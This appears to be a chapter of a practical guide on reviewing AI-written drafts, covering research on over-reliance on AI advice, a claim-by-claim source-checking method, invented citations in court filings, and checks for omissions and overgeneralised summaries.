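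Neither figure measures how often the AI misled people across all questions. In the first experiment, people opened the chat for only 52.8% of the questions on which it would give a wrong answer, so they followed wrong advice on about 42% of those questions (0.528 × 0.798). Even 42% overstates the harm, because the AI's wrong answers were ones people tend to reach by themselves. A participant who submitted "10 cents" after reading it in the chat may have believed it already. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

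For a reviewer, recognizing that a claim can't be confirmed is as important as spotting a wrong one. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied this in five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. Some could also get advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a model the researchers chose because it answered nearly all of these questions incorrectly.

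In one experiment 44% of responses were "I don't know" or something equivalent when there was no AI, and only 3% when people could consult it. Two later experiments also recorded how many answers were correct, which makes it possible to work out what replaced the missing "I don't knows". These are the results for participants who received no bonus for accuracy:

| Condition | Declined to answer | Correct | Wrong |
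| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI (third study) | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI advice on request | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI (fourth study) | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| AI advice shown automatically | 1% | 7% | 92% |

The AI more than doubled the share of wrong answers. The share of correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2% when the researchers pooled all the unpaid groups for which they had scored correctness. It would have stayed the same if people had used the AI only to fill gaps in their knowledge, so Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that some people must have given up answers they knew, or could have worked out, in favor of the AI's. Confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale in the one study that measured it. Small payments for accuracy made people somewhat more careful, but those with the AI still declined to answer far less often than those without it.

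The last row of the table is the closest to ordinary review, because a reviewer receives a draft's claims without asking for each one and has to decide which ones to doubt.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as the usual medical references. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Other physicians, who didn't know which group each participant was in, scored the answers.

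| Measure | Error-free recommendations | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted the AI. The scores are averages over all six cases, including the three for which both groups had sound advice. If the errors made no difference in those three, the reasoning score in the other three must have been about 28 points lower.

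The trial had no group working without the AI, so it compared physicians who had good advice for every case with physicians who had it for only half. Some of the second group probably lost points because the flawed advice misled them. Others may have found a case difficult and lacked the good advice the first group received. Only the first kind of loss is over-reliance, and the trial can't separate the two.

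A later trial suggests that some of the loss was avoidable. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes 72 AI-trained physicians who worked on six cases with recommendations from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations again contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a colored signal showing how reliable other AI models rated the recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The signal contained new information, so the improvement may not be due entirely to closer attention.

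In the 2023 paper *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues reported an experiment in which they gave GPT-4 to some of 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants. On a business problem chosen so that the model would tend to get it wrong, consultants who used GPT-4 worked faster than those without it but were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer. On tasks that suited the model, they worked faster and produced better work.

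### When trusting the model is reasonable

The consultants' results on the tasks that suited GPT-4 point to an obvious objection. If a source is usually right, following it without much thought can be a sensible policy, and an occasional mistake doesn't make it a bad one. Shaw and Nave themselves say that cognitive surrender is not inherently irrational. In their first experiment, people with an AI that was wrong about half the time still averaged about 51% correct, compared with 45.8% for people who had no AI. We can use the same results to estimate how often the AI had to be right for access to it to pay off:

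71.0 × share right + 31.5 × (1 − share right) = 45.8

The answer is about 36%, assuming people would treat a better or worse assistant the same way, which may not be true. But current models are right far more than 36% of the time on most questions.

People can also trust a model too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, about the same as the 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians with access would have done better to follow it more often.

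This is a good argument about people who ask a model for help, but it doesn't apply to people whose job is to review its drafts. Someone who asks for help benefits from every correct answer, while a reviewer is useful only when something in the draft is wrong. If 95% of an office's drafts are sound, a reviewer who approves them all will be right 95% of the time, but the office will send out as many faulty drafts as it would have with no reviewer. The office might reasonably decide that some drafts aren't worth reviewing, but it shouldn't count those drafts as reviewed.

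Another objection is that some of these experiments used a bad model on purpose. Marcoccia and colleagues did so because they couldn't have told over-reliance from good judgment if the model had been reliable. The fall from 27.5% to 9.2% therefore can't be used to predict what happens with a normal assistant. When they tried the same questions on GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three got the hardest one wrong but often got the others right.

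A better model makes fewer errors, but people may also trust it more and so miss a larger share of those that remain. The mammogram experiment gives some support for this. Dratsch and colleagues made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, and only 12 of the next 40 were wrong, but the radiologists still followed many of those 12. Nobody has run the film experiment with a model that is usually right, so we don't know whether people would be just as reluctant to say "I don't know".

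Puzzles also differ from professional work. The participants in the film experiments earned a basic fee of 30 pence, and none of them would have to explain a mistake to a patient or a judge. The trial by Qazi and colleagues partly addresses this limitation because it tested trained physicians on medical cases, although the patients were fictitious. The next section covers lawyers who filed briefs with invented citations even though they had a lot to lose.

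Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial of a chatbot called PreA, which assisted with some patients' consultations. The researchers found no signs that physicians were adopting the model's assessments directly. An automated classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had PreA's help from those of physicians who didn't, and the two groups showed no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence that the physicians weren't copying the model wholesale, but the trial didn't measure how many wrong statements they would have caught. PreA's output was also only an aid, whereas a reviewer starts from the model's text and may send it out unchanged.

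The finding that best withstands these objections is that people do worse when advice is wrong than when it is right. It holds for students, radiologists and physicians, and for sources that were right half the time or more. In the experiments that included people working alone, participants also did worse with wrong advice than with none. The size of the loss varies too much between tasks for an office to use any of the percentages as a forecast for its own drafts. The evidence that polish itself makes people check less is weaker. It comes mainly from the 2023 raters and from correlations in chat records, and the larger experiments didn't compare polished advice with clumsy advice.

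The increase in confidence is also fairly well established, at least for puzzles and trivia. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave asked people how sure they were after each answer. Confidence averaged 82.2% when the AI was available and 77.5% when it wasn't, and it was about the same whether the AI's answer was right or wrong. Still, the odds that an answer was correct rose by 22% for every 10 points of confidence. A reviewer's confidence in a draft is therefore some evidence that the draft is right, but too weak to replace checking the source.

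## Checking statements of fact against their sources

Reviewers who know that a fluent draft can be wrong still have to find out which of its statements are wrong. A methodical way is to compare the statements with their sources one at a time, in six steps:

1. Split the draft into claims.
2. Rank the claims by how much harm an error would do.
3. Confirm that each cited source exists, using a catalog, a database or the publisher's website.
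4. Open the source and find the passage that should support the claim.
5. Compare the claim with the passage. Check numbers and units, names, dates, the direction of any effect (did it rise or fall?) and the scope, meaning which people, places and period the statement covers.
6. Record the result for every claim, with the page where the passage appears.

The reviewer ranks the claims early so that, if time runs out, only the least dangerous ones are left unchecked. The reviewer checks that a source exists before reading any of it, because this often takes less than a minute and there is no passage to look for if the source doesn't exist.

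Splitting the draft matters because reviewers who look only for the errors they expect will miss others. In *PanCanBench*, Zhao, Damle and colleagues (2026) graded chatbots' answers to real questions from pancreatic cancer patients and their families against lists of criteria. Oncology fellows, who are doctors training as cancer specialists, had written a list for each question. The lists often didn't cover the models' mistakes, such as one model's description of the chemotherapy drug Abraxane as a targeted therapy. Zhao and colleagues therefore had software split the answers into single statements and check each one. OpenAI's o3, which scored highest on the lists, made factual errors more often than the company's other models.

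### An example with six claims

Suppose the housing office from the first section has been replacing old boilers. It asks a language model to draft a paragraph for a report to councilors, gives it some files and lets it search the web. The model produces this (the sources are as fictitious as the office):

> The council replaced 412 boilers in 2025, according to its annual repairs report. The same report shows that complaints about heating increased by 18%. A survey by the tenants' association found that most tenants are satisfied with their new boilers. Under the supply contract, the warranty covers parts and labor for ten years. A 2022 article by Hartley and Moss in *Domestic Boiler Safety* shows that homes with this type of boiler do not need carbon monoxide alarms. No other council in the region replaced as many boilers.

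The reviewer puts the claim about alarms first, since someone could die if the council stopped fitting them. The warranty claim comes second because an error there could lead the office to set aside too little money for repairs. The claim about complaints comes third because councilors may use it to judge the whole program.

The journal exists, but its index lists no article by Hartley and Moss. The reviewer also searches a library catalog for the authors and the subject, in case the model garbled the reference, and finds nothing. The reviewer deletes the whole sentence. Deleting only the citation would make the draft worse, because the dangerous advice would remain and the next reader would have nothing to look up.

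The tenants' association did publish the survey, and most tenants did say they were satisfied. But they were answering a question about how the engineers behaved during their visits, and the survey had no questions about the boilers. The reviewer can discover this only by reading the survey.

| Claim, most harmful first | What the reviewer found | Action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Homes don't need alarms | The journal exists but the article doesn't | Delete |
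| Warranty covers parts and labor for ten years | Ten years for parts, two for labor | Correct |
| Complaints increased by 18% | They fell from 1,150 to 943, which is 18% | Change to "fell" |
| Most tenants are satisfied with their boilers | The survey asked about engineers' visits | Delete |
| Council replaced 412 boilers in 2025 | The report gives the same number and year | Keep |
| No other council replaced as many | No source given, and no figures for other councils | Delete unless someone can get the figures |

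The councilors receive a much shorter paragraph: "The council replaced 412 boilers in 2025. Complaints about heating fell by 18%. The warranty covers parts for ten years and labor for two."

Five of the six claims contained errors, and checking only whether the sources existed would have caught just the invented article. A hurried reviewer might also have searched the repairs report for "18%", found it and moved on without noticing that the complaints had fallen.

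### Wrong numbers, reversed results and invented conclusions

Models make the same kinds of error in real technical documents. Eser, Gozin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing*, tested a system that summarizes laboratory and animal studies of new drugs. A drug company needs these summaries to ask the US Food and Drug Administration for permission to test a drug in people. The system used a 2024 OpenAI model. For one drug, it turned 61 study reports (18,870 pages) into first drafts in 3.7 hours.

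An experienced regulatory writer scored the drafts, and a panel of experts sorted their faults. Scores for correctness were above 89% in every part of the documents, but the panel still found these errors:

- The draft gave 11 hours for the onset of an effect when the correct figure was 7.
- It stated that a measurement had increased when it had decreased.
- It confused latency, the delay before an effect begins, with the effect's duration.
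- It claimed that an effect depended on the dose when the study showed no such relationship.
- It described adverse effects when the study had reported none.
- It gave a "no observed adverse effect level", a term for the highest dose that causes no detectable harm, for experiments done outside a living body.

A reviewer can catch the first two errors by comparing a number or a verb with the source. The last three are conclusions that go beyond the data, and checking the numbers may not expose them because every number in the sentence could be right. The reviewer also has to check whether the study drew that conclusion, or could have drawn it.

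Eser and colleagues recommend checking every number in detail. They also report that the drafts contained no "critical regulatory errors", but this is hard to accept, because the panel seems to have found an incorrectly attributed no-adverse-effect level, which the paper itself gives as an example of a critical error. Only one person scored the drafts, and the authors came from the software's vendor and from Takeda, the drug company that supplied the documents. The model is also two years old, so the list is more useful as a guide to what to look for than as a measure of how often these errors occur now.

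The paper puts the time saved at 97%, but that figure covers only the first draft, not the checking. A reviewer can't search 18,870 pages for the passage behind each sentence, so whoever sets up such a system should require the model to give a document name and page number for every claim. The model may get some of these wrong, but a reviewer can catch those errors quickly.

### How journalists rated AI answers about the news

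Journalists have checked AI answers against sources on a much larger scale. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, organized a study with the BBC and published it as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put the same 30 questions, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They based the questions on what audiences search for and asked them in 14 languages. Each prompt also included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible.

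In all, 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They judged accuracy (with a separate question about direct quotes), sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, added editorial comment, and context. For each, they could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". On accuracy, "some issues" meant minor inaccuracies that wouldn't materially mislead a reader, and "significant issues" meant inaccuracies that could. The sourcing question was whether the sources that the assistant provided supported its claims. Adding up the published counts for the four assistants gives these totals:

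| Rating | Accuracy | Sourcing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No issues | 50% | 42% |
| Some issues | 31% | 25% |
| Significant issues | 17% | 31% |
| Don't know | 2% | 2% |

The EBU's own headline figure for significant accuracy problems is 20%, because it also includes inaccurate quotes. Of the 1,053 answers with a direct quote, 12% had a significant problem with the quote. Across all criteria, 45% of answers had at least one significant issue.

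Gemini raised the sourcing figure a great deal. It had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 18% for the other three assistants together, and 42% of Gemini's answers contained no link to any specific page. Yet Gemini had the fewest significant problems on general accuracy, at 14% compared with 16% to 20% for the others. So an answer can be right even if its citations are useless, and a reviewer needs to record accuracy and sourcing separately.

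Many of the errors were small changes with large consequences. Gemini stated that buying disposable vapes would become illegal in Britain, but the new law banned selling and supplying them, not buying them. In an answer about a man cleared of murder, ChatGPT stated that the police had reopened their investigation after his exoneration. According to the BBC article it cited, they had begun while the appeal was still under way, and the journalist who rated the answer called the error unfair to the police. Perplexity put a union leader's words about pay cuts in quotation marks after rewriting most of them, so reviewers should compare quotes with the source word for word.

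The Finnish broadcaster Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that make an answer look well researched but don't support it. For example, Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT in an answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico but referred to only three. The others included articles on first-class train seats and a mumps outbreak. Most readers would not find out, since only 4% of people in a 27-market survey say they always or often click from chatbots to original sources, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*.

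The broadcasters have an interest in the results, because they compete with AI assistants for readers and want regulators to act. The instruction to use a particular broadcaster's reporting may also have led Gemini to cite sources it didn't have. However, project teams checked every significant issue the journalists reported, which should have removed many false alarms. The percentages are out of date, because the assistants have changed since. They were already improving then, as the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% between two rounds of testing at the BBC about six months apart. The way of rating answers is still a good model for an office that wants to audit its own drafts.

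### Invented sources in court filings and a consultant's report

The existence check is the easiest of the six steps, but many professionals have skipped it. In the best-known example, the 2023 New York case *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief that cited at least six court decisions invented by ChatGPT. When the other side and the judge questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also generated. The judge fined them $5,000. The existence check therefore has to use a record that the model didn't write.

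The researcher Damien Charlotin collects such cases from around the world in a database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The database listed fewer than 700 cases in December 2025 and more than 1,500 in June 2026, according to a column in The Irish Times. Robert (2026) reported in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that the count was 2,334 by November 23.

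The number of new cases has fallen from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, which Charlotin attributes largely to better models and tools. But the total grew by roughly 800 between June and November, while Charlotin had logged only 493 cases for the third quarter and the fourth so far. Many of the additions must therefore be older cases that were found late, and the counts for recent quarters may also rise as more cases are found.

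The newest language models almost never invent academic references, according to an analysis described in UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*. But in the same article, the medical AI researcher Maxim Topaz warned that invented references in scientific papers have increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including older ones.

Looking up citations wouldn't catch every error in Charlotin's collection. The company LawDistrict analyzed 3,609 errors and found that 53% were citations of cases that don't exist, 26% misrepresented real cases, and 20% were false quotations, according to Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings Faster Than Courts*. To catch the last two kinds, which make up nearly half of the errors, someone has to read the decision.

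A real court decision that says what the draft claims may no longer be valid, because a higher court may have overturned it. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, recommends using a free lookup tool to check that a case exists, reading it carefully to check that it supports the point, and using a citator, a service that tracks how later courts treated a decision, to check that it still stands. Sources outside law can also be out of date, so a price that matches last year's price list may be wrong.

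Specialist software hasn't removed the need for these checks. Legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering still gave false information 17% to 33% of the time, according to a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

Most of the people in the database represented themselves in court, but Hicks counts more than 800 cases that involved licensed lawyers. An article on Mondaq lists some of the large firms:

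- Sullivan & Cromwell apologized to a New York bankruptcy judge in April 2026 for a motion that contained invented citations. The opposing firm had found errors in its submissions.
- Pinsent Masons reported itself to the regulator of solicitors in England and Wales in May 2026 after filing inaccurate submissions. It had then used AI to write a letter of explanation, which misapplied the law.
- Latham & Watkins used Claude in 2025 to format the citations in an expert's statement. The source was real, but Claude gave it a false title and false authors.

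The Latham case shows why reviewers should wait until after the last edit to check that each cited source exists, even if that edit only changes the formatting. They should also check the title and authors, because a working link doesn't show that the rest of the reference is right.

Lawyers who cited several invented cases in a family dispute over an Oregon winery had to pay $110,000 in penalties. Judges have made the same mistake. In October 2026 a US appeals court dealt with a Mississippi judge's order that cited a nonexistent decision, quoted invented passages of a statute and attributed declarations to people who didn't exist. The judge's court called the errors "clerical" and acknowledged that a law clerk had used generative AI. The appeals court vacated the judge's injunction and ordered the case reassigned, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026).

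In June 2026 the consulting firm KPMG withdrew a report called *Redefining Excellence in the Age of AI* from some websites. The report included false case studies of how organizations such as the Swiss bank UBS and Britain's National Health Service used AI, according to The Irish Times' *KPMG the latest firm to be caught out using AI*. The research group GPTZero had identified the flaws. Reviewers can easily check a case study of a named organization before publication by asking the organization.

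These lists contain only errors that got through and that somebody later noticed. They don't show how many drafts reviewers corrected or how many were sound to begin with, so we can't use them to estimate how often reviewers catch errors or how often lawyers fail. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, "all things considered". The barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) covers 100 confirmed and suspected British incidents. People without lawyers account for 64% of the entries and legal teams for 18%, but Lee warns that these shares don't show which group makes more errors.

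Such lists probably also underrepresent misdescribed cases, because a judge's clerk can discover a nonexistent case with a quick search but has to read a real one to find out that the brief misdescribed it. The lists do show that even firms with a great deal to lose sometimes send out documents without looking up every citation.

### How much to check, and against what

Checking every claim is safest, but a draft with 40 claims takes two hours to check at three minutes per claim. Checking only the ten most consequential claims takes half an hour, which is a reasonable compromise for most everyday documents.

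When choosing which claims to check, reviewers should consider how likely each claim is to be wrong as well as how much harm an error could do. In the broadcasters' study, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. The assistants did worst on fast-changing stories, complicated timelines and detailed figures. A reviewer with time to check only one more claim should usually choose last week's casualty figure over a well-known fact of similar importance.

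The existence check is an exception and should cover every citation. Most of the biomedical papers in which Topaz found invented references contained only one or two, according to Fortune (2026). If a reviewer looks up ten of a paper's 40 references at random, the chance of finding a single invented one is 25%, and if there are two, the chance of finding at least one is 44%. Looking up all 40 may take less than an hour, and software can do much of it (covered in a later section).

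Reviewers must also decide whether to rely on the sources that the draft cites or search for their own. Opening the cited source is quicker, and it is the only way to find out whether it supports the claim. But the source may be poor or out of date. Copilot told the BBC's testers that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. A reviewer who checked the claim against the article without looking at the date would have approved it.

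An independent search can catch errors of this kind, along with sources that the model chose because they agreed with its answer. It takes longer than opening the cited source. It can also mislead if several websites have copied the same mistake, so the reviewer should look for the original record, such as the statute or the company's accounts. A sensible rule is to open the draft's source for each claim on the list and to search independently for the few that could do serious harm if wrong. For a summary of a meeting or a medical consultation, the reviewer should check the recording or transcript rather than the web.

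Some claims will remain unsettled after checking. The Swiss broadcaster SRF found that many of the numbers in a ChatGPT answer about China's exports were in neither of the sources it gave, which made the answer nearly impossible to verify. The reviewer can ask someone who would know, narrow the claim to what the source supports, or delete it. If readers need the information anyway, the reviewer can label it as unconfirmed, but this is a poor solution for a drug dose or safety instruction because some readers will follow it regardless.

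A claim may be true even if a reviewer can't find support for it. Perplexity, for example, found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about Elon Musk giving a Nazi salute and wrongly concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not given one. A reviewer who can't find support for a claim should record that and where they looked, so that a colleague with better access can continue the search. The form should have a box for "could not settle". In the film experiments described earlier, people shown an AI's answer rarely chose to say they didn't know, and a form that offers only "correct" and "incorrect" would give reviewers another reason to guess.

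## Finding omissions, lost qualifications and shifts of emphasis

The six-step check starts from the statements in the draft, so reviewers can't use it to find what the draft leaves out. They can confirm every sentence and still approve a misleading text.

*Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* describes an example that a rehabilitation clinician posted on the forum r/medicine. An AI-generated discharge summary from another hospital read well and listed the drugs started there, but it gave no reason for an unusual combination of painkillers or for the dose of an anticonvulsant. It also didn't mention whether the patient had had a seizure or whether anyone planned to reduce the dose. A reviewer could have checked each listed drug against the medication record, found every one correct and still missed these omissions.

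In some recent evaluations, omissions outnumber hallucinations. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* cites a 2026 study by Grolleau and colleagues in which 2 of 100 clinical summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro contained hallucinations and 25 had omissions. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI chart summaries and reported missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations. The 2026 scribe audit found the opposite, so the proportions evidently depend on the product and on how people count errors.

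A claim-by-claim check can catch a lost qualification if it appears in the same sentence of the source as the claim. But in many sources the qualification is somewhere else, such as in a footnote or the last paragraph. A reviewer who has already found a passage that supports the claim has little reason to keep reading.

A shift of emphasis is even harder to find this way, because no single sentence contains it. If a hotel guest writes five complaints and one compliment, a summary that mentions one of each gives the wrong impression even though every statement in it is accurate.

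### Listing the facts before reading the draft

To find these faults, the reviewer has to work in the other direction, from the source to the draft:

1. Read the source before opening the draft.
2. List the facts that the reader of the draft will need. Next to each, copy any hedge, condition or limit that applies to it, wherever it appears in the source.
3. Write one sentence that gives the source's overall message.
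4. Open the draft and look for each item on the list. Mark it as present, changed or missing.
5. Compare the overall message of the draft with the sentence from step 3.

A reviewer who reads the finished draft first may unknowingly accept its selection of what is important, just as people defer more to an AI's recommendation when they see it before forming their own view.

Here is an invented memo from a water engineer to a head teacher:

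> We tested the drinking water at Elm Road School on Tuesday. Lead was well below the legal limit at both kitchen taps and at every classroom tap. The fountain by the gym was over the limit, so nobody should drink from it until we have replaced the pipe. All these figures come from a portable kit, and the laboratory may revise them next week.

The school asks a language model to turn the memo into a letter:

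> Dear parents, Engineers tested the drinking water at Elm Road School on Tuesday. Lead was well below the legal limit at both kitchen taps and every classroom tap. Thank you for your support.

Both factual sentences match the memo almost word for word, so the letter passes a claim-by-claim check. It fails a check against a list that the reviewer made from the memo:

| Item on the list | Why parents need it | In the letter? |
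| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody should drink from the gym fountain | Children could swallow lead | Missing (omission) |
| The laboratory may revise all the figures | A tap that passed could turn out to be unsafe | Missing (lost qualification) |
| Kitchen and classroom taps were below the limit | They can see which water passed | Present |

The overall message is different too. The memo reports a problem at one fountain, but a parent who reads the letter will conclude that the water is fine. The corrected letter should start with the fountain: "Children should not drink from the fountain by the gym, where lead was over the legal limit. The kitchen and classroom taps were well below it, but the laboratory may revise these results next week."

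### What belongs on the list

Checking for every fact in the source would take too long, so reviewers can grade facts by importance. Fox and colleagues wrote a grading scheme for clinical notes that also works for other texts with small changes. A fact is "critical" if a competent reader would act differently without it, or if losing it would remove a protection against later harm, such as a record of an allergy. It is "supporting" if its loss would only make the record weaker, and "peripheral" otherwise.

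Written criteria like these seem to help. Two AI models grading the importance of the same details without the scheme agreed barely more often than chance, with a kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Two models using the scheme reached 0.66, but they were a different pair grading a different set of items. Two clinicians, one of them a study author, also applied the scheme. They matched the existing grades on 25 of 32 findings and were never more than one grade away.

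Knowing what models tend to leave out also helps. According to *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, the most frequent omissions were psychosocial context (such as stress or worries), normal findings and symptoms that the patient reported. Normal findings can matter, though they are easy to dismiss. If a doctor decided that a patient's chest pain came from a muscle because there were no signs of heart trouble, the next doctor needs to know that those signs were absent.

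Reviewers should check that words of degree match the source exactly. One of the chart summaries that the ten physicians commented on described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as "severe" when it was "moderate", an error that could lead to the wrong treatment.

### How software performed with and without a list

The best evidence for this procedure comes from tests of software. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of clean and flawed notes (described in the first section), of which 298 tested an omission and 202 an addition or alteration. They then asked language models to check the notes against transcripts of the consultations, leaving out five pairs whose consultations they had used to develop one of the prompts.

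The team tried eight simple checker designs, which varied in whether the instructions mentioned completeness, whether the model answered yes or no or gave a score out of ten, and whether it answered once or eight times. The main measure was how often a checker rated the flawed note worse than its clean copy, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. The designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Even the four designs with instructions to look for missing information scored only 0.54 to 0.63 on omissions.

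A real reviewer has no clean copy to compare with, so the team also counted how often each checker flagged a single note. The table shows two of the simple designs and two methods that list the facts first.

| Checker | Score on added or altered content | Score on omissions | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Clean notes that it flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple, score out of ten, asked eight times | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
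| Simple, yes or no, asked eight times | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Lists facts, then checks each separately | 0.66 | 0.80 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Lists and checks facts in a single prompt | 0.98 | 0.67 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The result in the second row is weaker than it looks because the checker also flagged nearly a third of the clean notes. Fox and colleagues think the simple designs failed because an omission leaves no text for the model to examine. Listing the facts replaces "is anything missing?" with a series of specific questions, such as "does the note record the clindamycin allergy?"

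The list itself accounted for only part of the benefit. When the team gave a simple checker a list of facts but still asked for one overall score, its result on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on a smaller set of pairs. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact gave 0.79. If people work in a similar way, a reviewer should tick off each item instead of reading the list and then judging the draft as a whole.

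The single-prompt method is weaker evidence that listing helps, because it also allowed more reasoning before the answer. A plain prompt with the same allowance did just as well at telling flawed notes from clean ones.

The results also show what a list can't do:

- Checking each fact separately made the software worse at spotting additions, since an invented sentence doesn't remove anything from the list. A reviewer therefore needs the claim-by-claim check as well.
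- If a fact had disappeared from its main place but survived elsewhere in the note, the fact-by-fact method flagged none of 57 cases and the single prompt flagged four. The surviving mention was nearly always under a different heading. Reviewers should check that each fact is where a reader will look for it.
- On real notes from commercial scribes, the two methods flagged 52% and 85% of the notes with a verified omission, but also 22% and 44% of notes in which an earlier audit had found nothing. Some of these apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the audit missed.

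The fact-by-fact method may have had an unfair advantage, because the team built the test by listing facts in much the same way. Fox and colleagues counter that a cruder version, with different prompts and another model extracting the facts, scored about as well. They also disclose that they build commercial evaluation tools and that the recommended method is their own.

### Whether a list helps people

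These results all come from tests of machines. No published experiment seems to compare people who list the facts first with people who don't, so the procedure's effect on the share of errors people catch is unknown.

It may well be smaller. The physicians who checked replies to patients caught omissions about as often as other errors, so people may not share the weakness that the list corrects in software. But clinicians who had the source beside them still missed half the omissions, so they have plenty of room to improve.

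A person's list will have gaps too. Fox and colleagues compared fact lists that people had written for 30 invented consultations with lists that software extracted from the transcripts. The software found 13 important facts, across 7 of the consultations, that were missing from the human lists. Most were advice about when to seek further help, or significant symptoms that the patient didn't have. A second person would probably catch some of these.

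The procedure also takes time. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025), family doctors took a median of about seven minutes to read and absorb a simulated patient record covering ten contacts with the practice, while GPT-4 summarized such a record in 16 seconds. A reviewer who reads the whole record for every draft will lose much of the time the model saved.

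The full procedure makes sense when a missing fact could do serious harm. It also makes sense to prepare a standard list for documents that an office produces often, because a reviewer can't look for a fact without knowing that it should be there. For letters about water tests, the list might include which outlets failed, what people should avoid and whether the results are final. An office shouldn't assume that reviewers will catch any particular share of omissions until it has tested its own.

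### When a summary claims more than the study

Lost qualifications are especially common in summaries of research. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes:

- **From the people studied to people in general.** A finding about patients in a trial becomes a statement about everyone with the disease.
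- **From past to present tense.** "Was associated with" becomes "is associated with".
- **From a finding to a recommendation.** One study described its results as supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet. The summary advised that doctors should consider it as a preferred diet.

In one example, a trial found that a weekly dose of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The model's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, omitting the dose, the period and the comparison with a placebo. A reviewer who searched the abstract for "dulaglutide" and "glycaemic control" would find both and might well approve the sentence.

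Peters and Chin-Yee also tried adding an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies. These are the results for 100 medical abstracts, of which 20% already contained at least one of the broader kinds of statement:

| Model | Broad statements with a plain request | With the instruction to avoid inaccuracies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
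| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

The instruction to be accurate worsened the results for every model in the table except Claude. Across the study, it nearly doubled the odds of a broad statement, and nobody knows why. An office therefore can't assume that asking for accuracy in the prompt reduces the need for review. The output of the three Claude models didn't differ significantly from the original abstracts, although the newest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came close to a significant difference.

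These percentages overstate the number of harmful errors. Peters and Chin-Yee counted any change of scope and didn't judge whether the evidence justified it. Many readers wouldn't object if "coffee did not increase" irregular heartbeats became "coffee does not increase" them. The recommendations and the claims of safety are more serious, because someone may act on them.

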